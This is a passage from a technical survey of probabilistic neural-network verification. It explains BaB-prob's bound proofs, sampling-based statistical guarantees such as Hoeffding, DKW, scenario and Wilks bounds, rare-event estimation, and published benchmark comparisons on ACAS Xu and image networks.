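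The system for the lower bound is (5/3)x ≤ 0 and −x ≤ 0. Only x = 0 satisfies it, so p_L = 0. The system for the upper bound is x − 2 ≤ 0 and −x ≤ 0, which holds for x from 0 to 2, so p_U = 0.477. Adding the bounds from the two branches gives L = 0.500 and U = 0.977.

A verifier could use x ≥ 0 to narrow the range of 2x − 2 to between −2 and 4. The tighter chord would raise L to 0.804. But CROWN and similar methods bound a preactivation using only the constraints in earlier layers, and both neurons are in the first layer.

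All of the remaining gap is in the branch x ≥ 0, so BaB-prob splits that branch on the sign of 2x − 2:

| Branch | f in the branch | p_L | p_U |
|---|---|---|---|
| x < 0 | 2 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 |
| x ≥ 0 and 2x − 2 < 0 | 2 − x | 0.3413 | 0.3413 |
| x ≥ 0 and 2x − 2 ≥ 0 | 4 − 3x | 0.0674 | 0.0674 |

Now L and U both equal Φ(4/3) ≈ 0.909, which proves the statement at η = 0.90 and refutes it at η = 0.95. Seven box cuts only narrowed the probability to between 0.905 and 0.915, because they had to approximate the point 4/3 step by step. Each branch here includes f > 0 as one more linear condition, so it needs no such approximation.

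### Why the bounds are valid

For a given branch, the inner region contains the inputs that satisfy the conditions for p_L, the true region contains those where C holds and f is positive, and the outer region contains those that satisfy the conditions for p_U. The bounds p_L and p_U are valid if the inner region lies within the true region and the true region lies within the outer region.

The linear functions for a deeper layer are valid only for inputs that satisfy the constraints in the earlier layers. If an input violates one of those constraints, bound propagation has used the wrong linear piece for a ReLU, and z_L may lie above z. Wang and Tsiotras therefore prove the inclusions layer by layer.

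In the first layer, the linear bounds z_L(x) ≤ z(x) ≤ z_U(x) hold on all of D. If z_L(x) ≥ 0, then z(x) ≥ 0, and if z_U(x) < 0, then z(x) < 0, so an input that meets the inner conditions for this layer satisfies the actual constraints. If z(x) ≥ 0, then z_U(x) ≥ 0, and if z(x) < 0, then z_L(x) < 0, so an input that satisfies the actual constraints also meets the outer conditions.

Assume that both inclusions hold for the first k − 1 layers, and take an input that meets the inner conditions up to layer k. By assumption, it satisfies the actual constraints in the first k − 1 layers. The linear functions for layer k are therefore valid at this input, and the argument for the first layer applies. An input in the true region satisfies the earlier constraints by definition, so the outer inclusion follows in the same way. Treating f as the last layer completes the proof.

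A split assigns every input of the old branch to exactly one of the two new branches, depending on whether z is negative. The true probabilities of the new branches therefore add up to that of the old one, and those of all branches in the list always add up to P(f(X) > 0). Adding the bounds of all branches thus gives L ≤ P(f(X) > 0) ≤ U in every round, so neither verdict can be wrong.

### Why the search ends

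Each split fixes the sign of one more neuron, and the network has finitely many. If BaB-prob does not stop earlier, it eventually reaches a point where no branch has an unstable neuron left. Bound propagation then needs no relaxation, so the linear bounds on f and on the preactivations are exact. The inner, true and outer regions are therefore the same, so p_L equals p_U in every branch, and L and U both equal the true probability p. BaB-prob then returns TRUE if p ≥ η and FALSE if p < η.

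This argument also covers the case p = η. If the threshold in the two-neuron example is exactly Φ(4/3), the two splits give L = η and BaB-prob returns TRUE, while PV never finishes. This advantage depends on exact integrals, since any numerical error in L could change the verdict when p = η.

The guarantee covers only the inputs in D. According to Wang and Tsiotras, the method works with general activation functions, and the proof of completeness extends to other piecewise linear ones. The proof fails for a smooth function such as tanh, because the function stays curved after any number of sign splits.

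The proof gives no useful limit on the running time, because the number of branches can grow exponentially, as in worst-case verification. In practice, BaB-prob relies on reaching the threshold before it has fixed most of the neurons' signs, so its running time depends heavily on which neurons it splits on.

### How uncertain a neuron's sign is

A split on a deep neuron can make the bounds worse. To see how, suppose that the output f of the two-neuron network is itself a hidden preactivation in a larger network,

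g(x) = 1.9 − ReLU(f(x)).

The new output g is positive when x > 0.1, an event with probability 0.460. On [−3, 3], the linear bounds on f are −1.5 − (7/6)x from below and 2 from above. They show that f is non-negative for x ≤ −9/7 but do not determine its sign for any larger x.

Before any split, the bounds on P(g(X) > 0) are 0 and 1. Splitting on the sign of f leaves the lower bound at 0. An input for which the sign of f is undetermined could belong to either branch, so BaB-prob has to count it in the upper bounds of both. These bounds are 0.998 and 0.901, and the overall upper bound U rises to their sum, 1.90, which is valid but uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

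Wang and Tsiotras measure this effect by the uncertainty level of a neuron. For a preactivation z in a branch, it is the probability

P(z_L(X) < 0 and z_U(X) ≥ 0)

that the linear functions do not determine the sign of z. In the example, f has an uncertainty level of 0.901.

The definition comes from the gap between p_L and p_U that remains after a split. In the new branch with the constraint z ≥ 0, the inner region requires z_L(x) ≥ 0, but the outer region requires only z_U(x) ≥ 0. Inputs in the outer region with z_L(x) < 0 therefore count towards p_U but not p_L, so the gap is at least the probability of these inputs. The same reasoning applies to the branch z < 0.

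Computing this minimum gap for every candidate neuron would take too long, because it depends on the new bounds for f and on all the other constraints. Dropping those conditions leaves only the two inequalities on z_L and z_U and gives the uncertainty level, which is at least as large as the minimum gap. The two inequalities also take little compute to evaluate. In CROWN and similar methods, splitting on z does not change z_L or z_U, so BaB-prob already has both functions from the branch it is about to split.

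An uncertainty level of 0 rules out this source of error, but the gap may still be large because other relaxed neurons can loosen the bounds on f. In the two-neuron example, the preactivation x has an uncertainty level of 0, yet the branch x ≥ 0 had a gap of 0.477 after the split.

### Choosing the neuron to split

The simpler of Wang and Tsiotras's two rules, BaB-prob-ordered, goes through the layers from the input side and picks any unstable neuron in the first layer that has one. No neuron in the earlier layers is unstable, so the chosen neuron's preactivation is an exact linear function of the input within the branch. Its linear functions z_L and z_U are therefore equal, and its uncertainty level is 0.

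This rule ignores how much a neuron affects the output. In the two-neuron example, both neurons have an uncertainty level of 0, but splitting on 2x − 2 first gives tighter bounds. The branch 2x − 2 < 0 then has exact bounds of 0.841, and the global bounds are 0.841 and 0.977 instead of 0.500 and 0.977, so one split proves the statement at η = 0.80. Splitting on 2x − 2 helps more because its chord lies up to 2.67 above its ReLU, while the chord for x lies only up to 1.5 above.

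The alternative, BaB+BaBSR-prob, takes such differences into account. It uses BaBSR, a score that Bunel and colleagues developed for worst-case verification, to estimate how much splitting each unstable neuron would raise the lower bound on f. It then selects the highest-scoring neuron whose uncertainty level does not exceed a fixed limit, which was 0.01 in most of the experiments. A suitable neuron always exists because those in the first unstable layer have an uncertainty level of 0.

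In the larger network with output g, this rule would reject f at first, however high its score, because 0.901 is far above the limit. The method would have to split first-layer neurons until the linear functions for f became tight enough.

The scores matter most for convolutional networks. In image classification, one layer of a convolutional network can have tens of thousands of neurons, compared with hundreds or thousands in a fully connected network. Splitting these neurons in order can use up the available time on ones that hardly affect f. Wang and Tsiotras found that the scores reduced the number of splits on convolutional networks by up to two orders of magnitude, but that the ordered rule generally needed fewer splits on fully connected networks.

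## Statistical guarantees from sampling

Unlike the methods described so far, which analyse the network's weights, a sampling method only has to run the network. It draws n inputs from the distribution, counts how many outputs meet the specification, and turns the count into a statement about P(f(X) > 0) that is correct with a stated confidence.

The network can therefore have any architecture, including smooth activation functions, and its owner can keep the weights secret. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certification for AI regulation, says sampling has advantages over formal methods because it works on black boxes and scales to modern networks with very many parameters. The number of runs does not depend on how many inputs or neurons the network has, although each run takes longer on a larger network.

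### How many runs a given accuracy takes

Write p for P(f(X) > 0) and p̂ for the share of the n runs that meet the specification. Let B_i be 1 if run i meets it and 0 otherwise. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative random quantity with mean m is at least t with probability at most m/t. Applied to the exponential of s(B_1 + … + B_n − np), for any s > 0, it gives

P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−snε) · E[e^(s(B_1 − p))] · … · E[e^(s(B_n − p))].

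The expected values multiply because the runs are independent. Hoeffding showed that each of them is at most e^(s²/8), because B_i lies between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is then at most e^(−snε + ns²/8), which is smallest at s = 4ε:

P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

This is at most δ if

n ≥ ln(1/δ)/(2ε²).

With that many runs, p is at least p̂ − ε with confidence 1 − δ, so a verifier can return TRUE when p̂ − ε ≥ η.

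In the two-neuron example, the true probability exceeds η = 0.90 by 0.0088. Reducing ε to this size at δ = 10⁻⁴ takes about 60,000 runs. With ε at that size, the verifier returns TRUE only if p̂ is at least as large as p, which happens about half the time. Increasing the number of runs to about 240,000 halves ε and raises the chance of a TRUE verdict to at least 0.9999.

A user who doesn't know p cannot calculate this number in advance. Sampling until the result looks convincing would invalidate the stated confidence, because each look at the data adds another chance of error. One remedy is to allow an error probability of δ/2 at the first look, δ/4 at the second and so on, so that the total never exceeds δ. PROVERO's tolerance above the threshold handles the cases where p is closest to the threshold. Baluta and colleagues report that PROVERO needs far fewer samples than the methods they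 compared it with.

### When no run fails

Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful for rare failures. Let q = 1 − p be the probability of a violation. Showing that q is below 10⁻⁶ with ε = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 10⁻⁴ would take 4.6 trillion runs. A direct argument needs far fewer. If the violation probability were q or more, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent runs would be at most

(1 − q)ⁿ ≤ e^(−qn).

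This is at most δ if n ≥ ln(1/δ)/q, so about 9.2 million runs without a violation are enough.

| Aim, at δ = 10⁻⁴ | Formula | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound within 0.01 of the observed share | ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) | 46,000 |
| Lower bound within 0.001 of the observed share | ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) | 4.6 million |
| Violation probability below 10⁻³, none seen | ln(1/δ)/q | 9,200 |
| Violation probability below 10⁻⁶, none seen | ln(1/δ)/q | 9.2 million |

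A network with a violation probability of 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the allowed maximum, would still fail this test about 60% of the time, because at least one of the 9.2 million runs would violate the specification. A test designed in advance to allow one violation needs about 11.8 million runs.

### SAVER: testing a set and resizing it

SAVER, the toolbox of Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, uses both kinds of argument. It describes the set C of acceptable outputs by a signed distance function g, which gives an output's distance from the boundary of C, with a minus sign for outputs inside. The toolbox solves two problems:

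1. Does P(g(f(X)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − Δ hold?
2. If not, what is the smallest θ for which P(g(f(X)) ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − Δ? This is the distance by which C has to grow. A negative θ means that C can shrink.

The two-neuron example fails the first problem at η = 0.95. The answer to the second is θ = 0.66, which lets y2 exceed y1 by up to 0.93.

SAVER's first approach uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. With n ≥ ln(2/β)/(2ε²) samples and confidence 1 − β, the share of samples with g ≤ t is within ε of the true probability for every t at once. The same samples can therefore be used for every θ. SAVER chooses the θ at which the observed share equals 1 − Δ, but the inequality then guarantees only that the true probability is at least 1 − Δ − ε. A guarantee of 1 − Δ would require an observed share of 1 − Δ + ε.

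The second approach, scenario optimisation, takes θ to be the largest value of g in the sample. It requires

n ≥ (1/Δ) · (e/(e − 1)) · (ln(1/β) + 1).

For Δ = β = 0.001 the formula gives 12,510 runs, compared with 3,800,452 for the DKW approach with ε = 0.001. The formula comes from a theorem that allows several decision variables, and for θ alone the no-failure argument gives a smaller number. If the chosen θ covered less than 1 − Δ of the probability, all n samples would have fallen in a set of probability below 1 − Δ, which happens with probability at most (1 − Δ)ⁿ, so 6,908 runs are enough.

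The scenario approach uses a smaller sample, but its bound can be looser because θ has to cover even the most extreme output observed. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues tested a small network with Cauchy inputs, which occasionally take enormous values, against a disc of radius 20,000. The DKW approach shrank the disc to a radius of 767, and the scenario approach only to 16,221. A positive θ from the scenario approach also does not refute the original specification, because a single bad sample is enough to produce it.

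In another example, f is a whole simulation. A network estimates a taxiing aircraft's position from noisy camera images, and a controller uses the estimate to steer. The specification requires the aircraft to be within 1 metre of the centreline after 100 metres, with probability 0.9. After 381 simulated runs, which took two hours, SAVER reported that the system did not meet the specification. It proposed widening the limit by 0.9 metres with the DKW approach or 1.25 metres with the scenario approach. Since ε was 0.1, the DKW figure guarantees a probability of only 0.8.

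### ε-ProVe: where the safe inputs are

An estimate of p does not show which inputs are safe. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) combines sampling with input splitting to find them. Its method, ε-ProVe, draws n uniform samples from a box and runs the network on them. It records the box as safe if f is non-negative on all the samples, and as unsafe if f is negative on all of them. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and repeats the procedure on both halves, until the boxes reach a minimum side length ε. ε-ProVe thus uses sampling to classify boxes, where PV uses CROWN.

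The guarantee for one box is the no-failure argument again, in a form due to the statistician Samuel Wilks. If more than a share 1 − R of the box were unsafe, all n samples would be safe with probability below Rⁿ. For m boxes to meet this limit together with confidence α, the theorem requires

n ≥ ln(1 − α^(1/m))/ln R.

With α = 99.9% and R = 99.5%, Marzari and colleagues find that 3,250 samples per box are enough for up to 10,000 boxes. They use 3,500, and their main tests finished in about a minute or less. In the theorem, m is the number of boxes that ε-ProVe returns, although ε-ProVe could wrongly accept any box it tests. Counting every tested box changes little, since doubling m adds only about 140 samples per box.

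A box recorded as safe may still contain violations. If 0.1% of a box is unsafe, 3,500 samples all miss the unsafe part about 3% of the time. Recording the box as safe is still consistent with the guarantee, because 0.1% is below the limit of 0.5%. This limit applies to the unsafe fraction of the box's volume. For a Gaussian input, one would draw the samples in each box from the Gaussian restricted to that box, and 1 − R would then limit the probability of a violation given that the input lies in the box.

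The theorem also guarantees that the returned boxes cover at least a share ((k − 2)/k)^d of the safe volume, where d is the number of inputs and the safe set divides into boxes with sides of at least kε. This guarantee requires 1 − R < ε^d. With R = 99.5% and five inputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, ε must exceed 0.34, which limits k to at most 2 and makes the guaranteed share zero. The number of boxes and the coverage depend on d, although the number of samples per box does not.

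CountingProVe, the randomised method from *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, gives confidence bounds on the total unsafe share. It cuts the input box at the median of some sampled violations, keeps one side at random, and repeats this until the remaining piece is small enough to count its violations exactly. After s cuts, each violation has probability 2⁻ˢ of being in that piece, so multiplying the count by 2ˢ gives the right total on average. CountingProVe multiplies by 2^(s−β) instead, which makes the average too low by a factor of 2^β. By Markov's inequality, one such estimate exceeds the true total with probability at most 2^(−β). The lower bound is the smallest of t independent estimates, which exceeds the true total with probability at most 2^(−βt), or 0.8% for β = 0.02 and t = 350. Applying the same procedure to the safe inputs gives the upper bound. Poorly placed cuts loosen the bounds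 but don't lower the confidence.

### Multilevel splitting for rare failures

Unless it assumes something about the network, a black-box method cannot show with high confidence that the violation probability is below 10⁻⁶ using much fewer than a million runs. Suppose the input distribution is divided into a million equally likely cells. One network never fails, and another behaves identically except in one randomly chosen cell, where it always fails. Until a run hits that cell, the outputs don't depend on which cell was chosen. Since n runs reach at most n cells, they find the failure with probability at most n/10⁶.

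Rare-event methods assume that the outputs do give clues. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) uses adaptive multilevel splitting, which approaches the failure region through a series of events that are each only moderately rare. Suppose that failure in the two-neuron example means f(x) < −11, which occurs when x > 5 and has probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The method starts with 10,000 random inputs and keeps the 1,000 with the lowest values of f, which lie above roughly x = 1.28. It copies these at random until there are 10,000 again, then moves each copy by many small random steps. It rejects any step that leaves the region x > 1.28 and chooses the others so that the sample follows the input distribution restricted to that region. The lowest tenth of the new values of f gives the next limit, near x = 2.33. Four more rounds move the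 limit to about 4.75, and about 29% of the last sample lies above 5. The estimated probability of failure is therefore about 0.1⁶ × 0.29 = 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.

The number of network runs grows with the number of levels, and so with the logarithm of 1/q instead of 1/q itself, but each level needs many runs. Webb and colleagues used 1,000 steps for each of 10,000 inputs, or ten million runs per level. The six levels above would take 60 million runs, compared with about 350 million for a plain estimate with a relative error of 10%. The difference becomes much larger for rarer failures.

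On 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, the method found violations of all 172 properties that have any, and none for the other 328. Plain sampling with ten billion inputs missed the violations of eight properties. On an image classifier with about two million parameters, the method's estimates agreed with those from plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare the two.

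A violation found in this way is a genuine counterexample, but the estimated probability has no comparable guarantee. The estimate is correct on average if the method samples perfectly from every restricted distribution and the property's value has a continuous distribution. But a finite number of random steps does not sample perfectly, and a ReLU network can be constant over a whole region, as the two-neuron network is for x < 0. Even an estimate that is correct on average would not have a known error probability. When the running estimate falls below a preset limit, which was e⁻²⁵⁰ in one experiment, the method stops and reports zero. This does not show that the true probability is below the limit, because the samples may have moved towards one region and missed another.

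*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) shows such an error in importance sampling, a related technique that draws inputs from a distribution concentrated on suspected failures and weights them to correct for this. In a two-dimensional example with three failure regions, an adaptive method missed the third region and gave a biased probability estimate. The paper proposes using distributions with heavier tails to explore more widely.

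In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) replace the hand-chosen quantity that defines the levels with a learned measure of how close an input is to known failures. On misclassified MNIST digits, their mean absolute error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of the traditional method, which consistently overestimated the probability. They also prove a bound that remains valid if the user stops at any level. The ratio of the estimate to the true probability starts at 1 and, by assumption, does not rise on average from one level to the next. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this ratio ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. At δ = 0.05, the estimate stays below 20 times the true probability with 95% confidence. The bound limits only overestimation, whereas a safety claim has to rule out underestimation. The assumption also permits estimates that are too low on average.

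### Combining sampling with bounds on the network

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) obtains a high-confidence bound from importance sampling by drawing a share λ of the inputs from the original distribution. No weight then exceeds 1/λ, so inequalities for bounded variables apply again. The limit on black-box methods still applies. If the search never came near some failure region, only the inputs drawn from the original distribution can be relied on to find it, so ruling out such a region takes up to 1/λ times as many runs as plain sampling.

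Looking inside the network avoids the limit. Mangal, Nori and Orso (*Robustness of Neural Networks*, 2019) first compute a region that provably contains all violations, then use importance sampling to estimate how much of it violates the property. If this region has probability 10⁻⁴, showing that fewer than 1% of the inputs in it are violations is enough to show that the overall violation probability is below 10⁻⁶. At δ = 10⁻⁴, this takes 921 runs without a violation instead of 9.2 million.

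In *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli use sampling inside a worst-case verifier. Their method, PT-LiRPA, replaces the proved range of each preactivation with the smallest and largest values observed on random inputs, and leaves the rest of the verifier unchanged. On a small demonstration network with a true minimum of −33, the sampled ranges raise CROWN's lower bound from −42 to −34.4.

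The function h(x) = 1.2 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(2x − 2) on [−2, 2] shows why. Its minimum is 0.2, but the best linear bound was −0.3. If h were a preactivation in a larger network, a verifier using that bound would have to treat the neuron as unstable. With ten thousand random inputs, the verifier would estimate the range as roughly 0.2 to 1.2 and correctly treat the neuron as stable. But if h also dipped below zero on an interval of width 0.0001, the same number of samples would miss the dip with probability 0.78, and the verifier could then certify a network that fails there. Li and colleagues avoid this risk because they use samples only to guide the cuts.

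Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli offer two guarantees. The weaker one uses Wilks's formula to ensure, with a chosen confidence, that the final linear bound holds on at least a share R of the input region. For 2,000 neurons, R = 99.9% and 99% confidence, their formula requires about 24 million samples per neuron. Testing f's output directly on 4,605 sampled inputs and finding no violation would support the same claim about f, so this guarantee gives little reason to use the method.

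The stronger guarantee covers every input in the region. To obtain it, the method uses extreme value theory to widen each sampled range by a margin calculated from the gaps between the most extreme values. Each range is then correct with probability at least 1 − 2p, and all m neurons have correct ranges with probability at least 1 − 2mp. This result is asymptotic and assumes that the extreme values follow a particular kind of distribution, whose shape the method has to estimate. There is no formula for how many samples suffice.

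An overall confidence of 99% with 2,000 neurons requires p = 0.0000025. In a test on an MNIST network, however, the margins already made the bounds looser than α-CROWN's once 1 − p rose above 0.995. This is hard to reconcile with the gains over α-CROWN that the paper reports at 99% overall confidence. During branch and bound, PT-LiRPA estimates new ranges for every subproblem, so the error probabilities should add up across subproblems as well as neurons, but the stated confidence stays at 1 − 2mp.

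On two sets of image problems from earlier verification competitions, α,β-CROWN left 8 of 96 problems undecided. With sampled ranges, it declared all eight safe, and the total running time fell from about 50 minutes to 14. Counterexamples found by the verifier's gradient search are still certain, but the eight additional "safe" verdicts are correct only if the sampled ranges missed no values that would change the verdict.

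## Which methods decide which problems: the published comparisons

PV and BaB-prob differ in speed more than in what they can decide. Wang and Tsiotras ran both without a time limit on 60 tiny random networks with 5 or 16 inputs, and both gave the right verdict every time. PROVEN, which uses a single relaxation, reached a verdict on nine of them. Under a time limit, the number of inputs matters most. Cutting the input space into boxes usually works well with up to about five inputs, but splitting on hidden neurons decides far more problems than box cutting does when there are thirty or more inputs. In one experiment that seems to contradict this, a box-cutting method ran for two hours on networks with five inputs without finishing.

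### Few inputs: PV against older tools

Boetius and colleagues deliberately tested PV on weak hardware, a desktop computer with a four-core processor from 2013 and no graphics processor. They copied the running times of the competing tools SpaceScanner and ProVe_SLR from the original publications, which used faster machines, because SpaceScanner's code is not public and ProVe_SLR needs a very large amount of computation.

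They ran FairSquare themselves, on problems from FairSquare's developers. Three networks with one or two hidden neurons predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and each is checked against two fairness requirements under three input distributions. The time limit was 15 minutes. PV solved four problems that FairSquare did not, each in less than a minute. On the problems that both solved, PV took a median of 4 seconds and at most 17, while FairSquare took a median of 44 seconds and at most 657.

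The comparison with SpaceScanner uses one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. For each of 25 reference inputs, the task is to bound the probability of each of the network's five possible outputs under a small random perturbation, which gives 125 problems. PV took 21 seconds on average and at most 209, while SpaceScanner's reported average was 33 minutes on a server with 46 threads. The problems were not identical, because Boetius and colleagues had to draw their own reference inputs. Only two of the network's five inputs vary in this test.

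All five vary in the next test, which asks how often an ACAS Xu network violates a safety property when the input is uniform over the region that the property covers. The results for one network, labelled 4,3, were:

| Method | Time | Violation probability | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV | 10 seconds | 0.17% to 2.92% | certain |
| PV | 1 minute | 0.61% to 2.26% | certain |
| PV | 1 hour | 1.12% to 1.75% | certain |
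| ProVe_SLR | 8 hours 46 minutes | 1.43% | exact value |
| ε-ProVe | 65 seconds | at most 3.61% | 99.9% confidence |

ProVe_SLR also cuts the input space into boxes, but continues until it has the exact value. PV gives useful bounds much sooner but then slows down, and the gap between its bounds shrinks by a factor of only 2.6 between one minute and one hour. This fits the earlier estimate that halving the gap with n inputs takes about 2^(n−1) times as many boxes. By that estimate, sixty times as much work should narrow the gap by a factor of 2.8 for five inputs.

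The sampling method ε-ProVe compares better with PV when violations are rarer. On network 4,9, where the true violation rate is 0.15%, ε-ProVe gave an upper limit of 0.73% after 20 seconds, while PV's upper bound was still 1.55% after a minute. PV produced a tighter bound in less time in 13 of 36 such comparisons.

Boetius and colleagues also looked for where PV fails on their census problems. It decided demographic parity in under 30 minutes with up to seven input variables, but not within an hour with eight. With up to three variables, running the network on every possible input was faster than PV. Network size hardly mattered. With four variables, PV took about as long for a layer of 10,000 neurons as for a layer of ten. This surprised Boetius and colleagues, who point out that the larger networks performed no better at the task and need not have a more complicated decision boundary. The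 result therefore may not carry over to tasks that need a large network.

### Many inputs: images and competition benchmarks

Wang and Tsiotras tested networks with up to 3,072 inputs on an RTX 4090 graphics processor, with a threshold of η = 0.95 and a limit of 120 seconds per problem. For each MNIST and CIFAR-10 network, they tested 30 images with Gaussian noise and measured the share on which a method reached a verdict, either TRUE or FALSE. The two BaB-prob columns differ in how the method picks the next neuron, either layer by layer ("ordered") or by its estimated effect on the output ("scored").

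| Network | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob, ordered | BaB-prob, scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 layers of 256 neurons | 23% | 23% | 100% | 87% |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 7% | 7% | 57% | 20% |
| MNIST, 2 convolutional layers, 32 channels | 23% | 0% | 53% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 256 neurons | 60% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers, 32 channels | 3% | 0% | 13% | 33% |

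The average running times show that PV does so poorly here because it decided an image in a fraction of a second or not at all. Cutting boxes for two minutes apparently decided no more images. On the first network, PV failed on 23 of the 30 images, and 23 runs of 120 seconds account for an average of 92.00 seconds per image. The reported average is 92.01 seconds, so PV must have decided the other seven images almost instantly. The same calculation leads to the same conclusion for every MNIST and CIFAR-10 network in the experiment.

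This also explains how PROVEN can beat PV without splitting. To succeed on its first box, PV has to prove the specification for every input in that box, which is a worst-case proof. PROVEN only has to show that its linear lower function is positive with probability 0.95. On the smallest convolutional MNIST network, PROVEN decided 97% of the images in 0.03 seconds each, and PV decided 20%.

BaB-prob is less effective on larger convolutional networks. The 33% in the last row is the best result any method achieved on that network.

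Wang and Tsiotras also adapted problems from VNN-COMP 2025, the field's annual competition. They took an input region and an output condition from each problem and replaced the worst-case question with a probabilistic one, using Gaussian noise scaled to the region. The last column of the table gives results for the better of the two BaB-prob versions.

| Benchmark | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob |
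|---|---|---|---|---|
| linearizenn | 4 | 20% | 100% | 95% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| cersyve (control tasks) | 2 to 5 | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| safenlp | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99.8% |
| collins_rul_cnn | 400 to 800 | 92% | 94% | 97% |
| relusplitter (MNIST) | 784 | 19% | 19% | 100% |
| cifar100 | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 57% |

BaB-prob overtakes PV somewhere between 5 and 30 inputs, but no benchmark in the set falls within that range. On ACAS Xu, PV averaged about 6.5 seconds on the problems it decided, so cutting boxes helped there. BaB-prob probably struggles on ACAS Xu because the signs of a network's 300 hidden neurons can combine in very many ways, as the exact ProbStar search showed.

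Two benchmarks do not fit the pattern. BaB-prob solved every cersyve problem, although these have at most five inputs, so low input dimension does not guarantee that PV wins. PV did well on collins_rul_cnn despite its hundreds of inputs, but most of those problems are easy, since PROVEN decided 92% of them with a single relaxation.

### Tightening the bounds without a threshold

Li and colleagues measured how tightly methods bound the probability, without testing it against a threshold. They compared their regression-tree method with ProbStar and with a basic branch and bound that always halves the longest side of a box. The tests used nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs. The two methods that split boxes ran on an RTX 4090 and stopped once every undecided box had a probability below 0.00001. ProbStar, which runs only on CPUs, discarded branches with a probability below the same limit.

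The regression-tree method finished in 47 to 386 seconds, with gaps between 0.015 and 0.076. ProbStar took 145 to 747 seconds, with gaps between 0.046 and 0.120. The regression-tree method was also faster on every network when neither tool used parallel computation, so the graphics processor does not explain the whole difference in speed. The basic branch and bound did not finish on any of the nine networks within two hours.

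In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used nine networks with tanh activations, trained to imitate the ACAS Xu networks. ProbStar cannot handle these. They stopped both remaining methods after 30 minutes at the latest and reported whatever bounds each had reached. Comparing all the published bounds with two possible thresholds shows how many networks they would settle:

| Networks | Method | Settled at η = 0.90 | Settled at η = 0.95 |
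|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Regression trees | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| ReLU | ProbStar | 5 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| tanh | Regression trees | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| tanh | Basic branch and bound | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

The regression-tree method had the smaller gap because its lower bounds were much higher, but ProbStar's upper bound was tighter on eight of the nine ReLU networks. On network 2-2, for instance, the regression-tree bounds were 0.924 and 0.992, and ProbStar's were 0.893 and 0.980. Only ProbStar's result would refute the statement at η = 0.985. If both results are correct, the probability lies between 0.924 and 0.980.

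The rocket lander is harder. Its controller has nine inputs and five hidden layers of 20 neurons, and the two properties require it to counteract a tilt to the right or to the left. Li and colleagues raised the limit for undecided boxes to 0.001 and left out the basic branch and bound because they considered nine inputs too many for it.

| Network and property | Gap, regression trees | Time | Gap, ProbStar | Time |
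|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 0, right tilt | 0.652 | 34 s | 0.715 | 141 s |
| Network 0, left tilt | 0.265 | 24 s | 0.832 | 225 s |
| Network 1, right tilt | 0.231 | 19 s | 0.554 | 225 s |
| Network 1, left tilt | 0.079 | 13 s | 0.357 | 117 s |

With a gap of 0.652, the lower bound is at most 0.348, which is too low to confirm any requirement a safety engineer would set. The method stopped after 34 seconds because all the remaining boxes, which must number more than 650, were within the size limit. A longer run with a lower limit would narrow the gap, but the experiment does not show how quickly.

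### Why box cutting succeeds and times out on the same networks

All three groups ran some form of box cutting on ACAS Xu, but under very different conditions:

| | Boetius and colleagues | Wang and Tsiotras | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | PV | PV | Basic branch and bound |
| Input distribution | Uniform | Gaussian | Gaussian |
| Stops when | Time is up | The bounds settle η = 0.95 | Every undecided box is below 0.00001 |
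| Time allowed | Up to 1 hour | 120 seconds | 2 hours |
| Outcome | Gaps of 0.002 to 0.006 | 92% decided | None finished |

The stopping condition probably matters most. In the two-neuron example, PV refutes the statement at η = 0.95 after four cuts, but it needs 18 to bring the probability of the one undecided interval below 0.00001. The difference is modest with one input because only one interval stays undecided. With five inputs, thousands of boxes can lie along the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, and each has to shrink below the limit. Even the regression-tree method ended with more than 7,600 undecided boxes on one network.

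A run that does not meet this stopping condition still has valid bounds, but Li and colleagues did not report them for the runs that timed out. They did report them in the tanh experiment, where the same basic method had narrowed the probability to between 0.962 and 1 on one network after 30 minutes. Those bounds would be enough to decide the question for η = 0.95, although the method had not met its stopping condition.

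The splitting rule also differs. Li and colleagues cite PV as the source of their baseline, but their baseline halves the longest side, which can waste cuts on an input that hardly affects the output. The experiments of Boetius and colleagues ran PV with BaBSB, which estimates how much each possible cut would improve the bounds. The two-hour time-outs are therefore evidence about a simplified version of PV.

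The two groups also checked different conditions. Both refer to the second ACAS Xu property, which concerns the network's first output, the advice "clear of conflict". Boetius and colleagues count a violation when that output is the largest of the five, but Li and colleagues count one when it is the smallest. They report on different networks, too. After one minute on the 2013 processor, PV had gaps of about 0.016 on all three of its networks, close to the smallest gap that the regression-tree method reached on a modern graphics processor. These results show that cutting boxes can give tight bounds on ACAS Xu within minutes, but the experiments differ too much to rank the two methods.

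### Limits of the evidence

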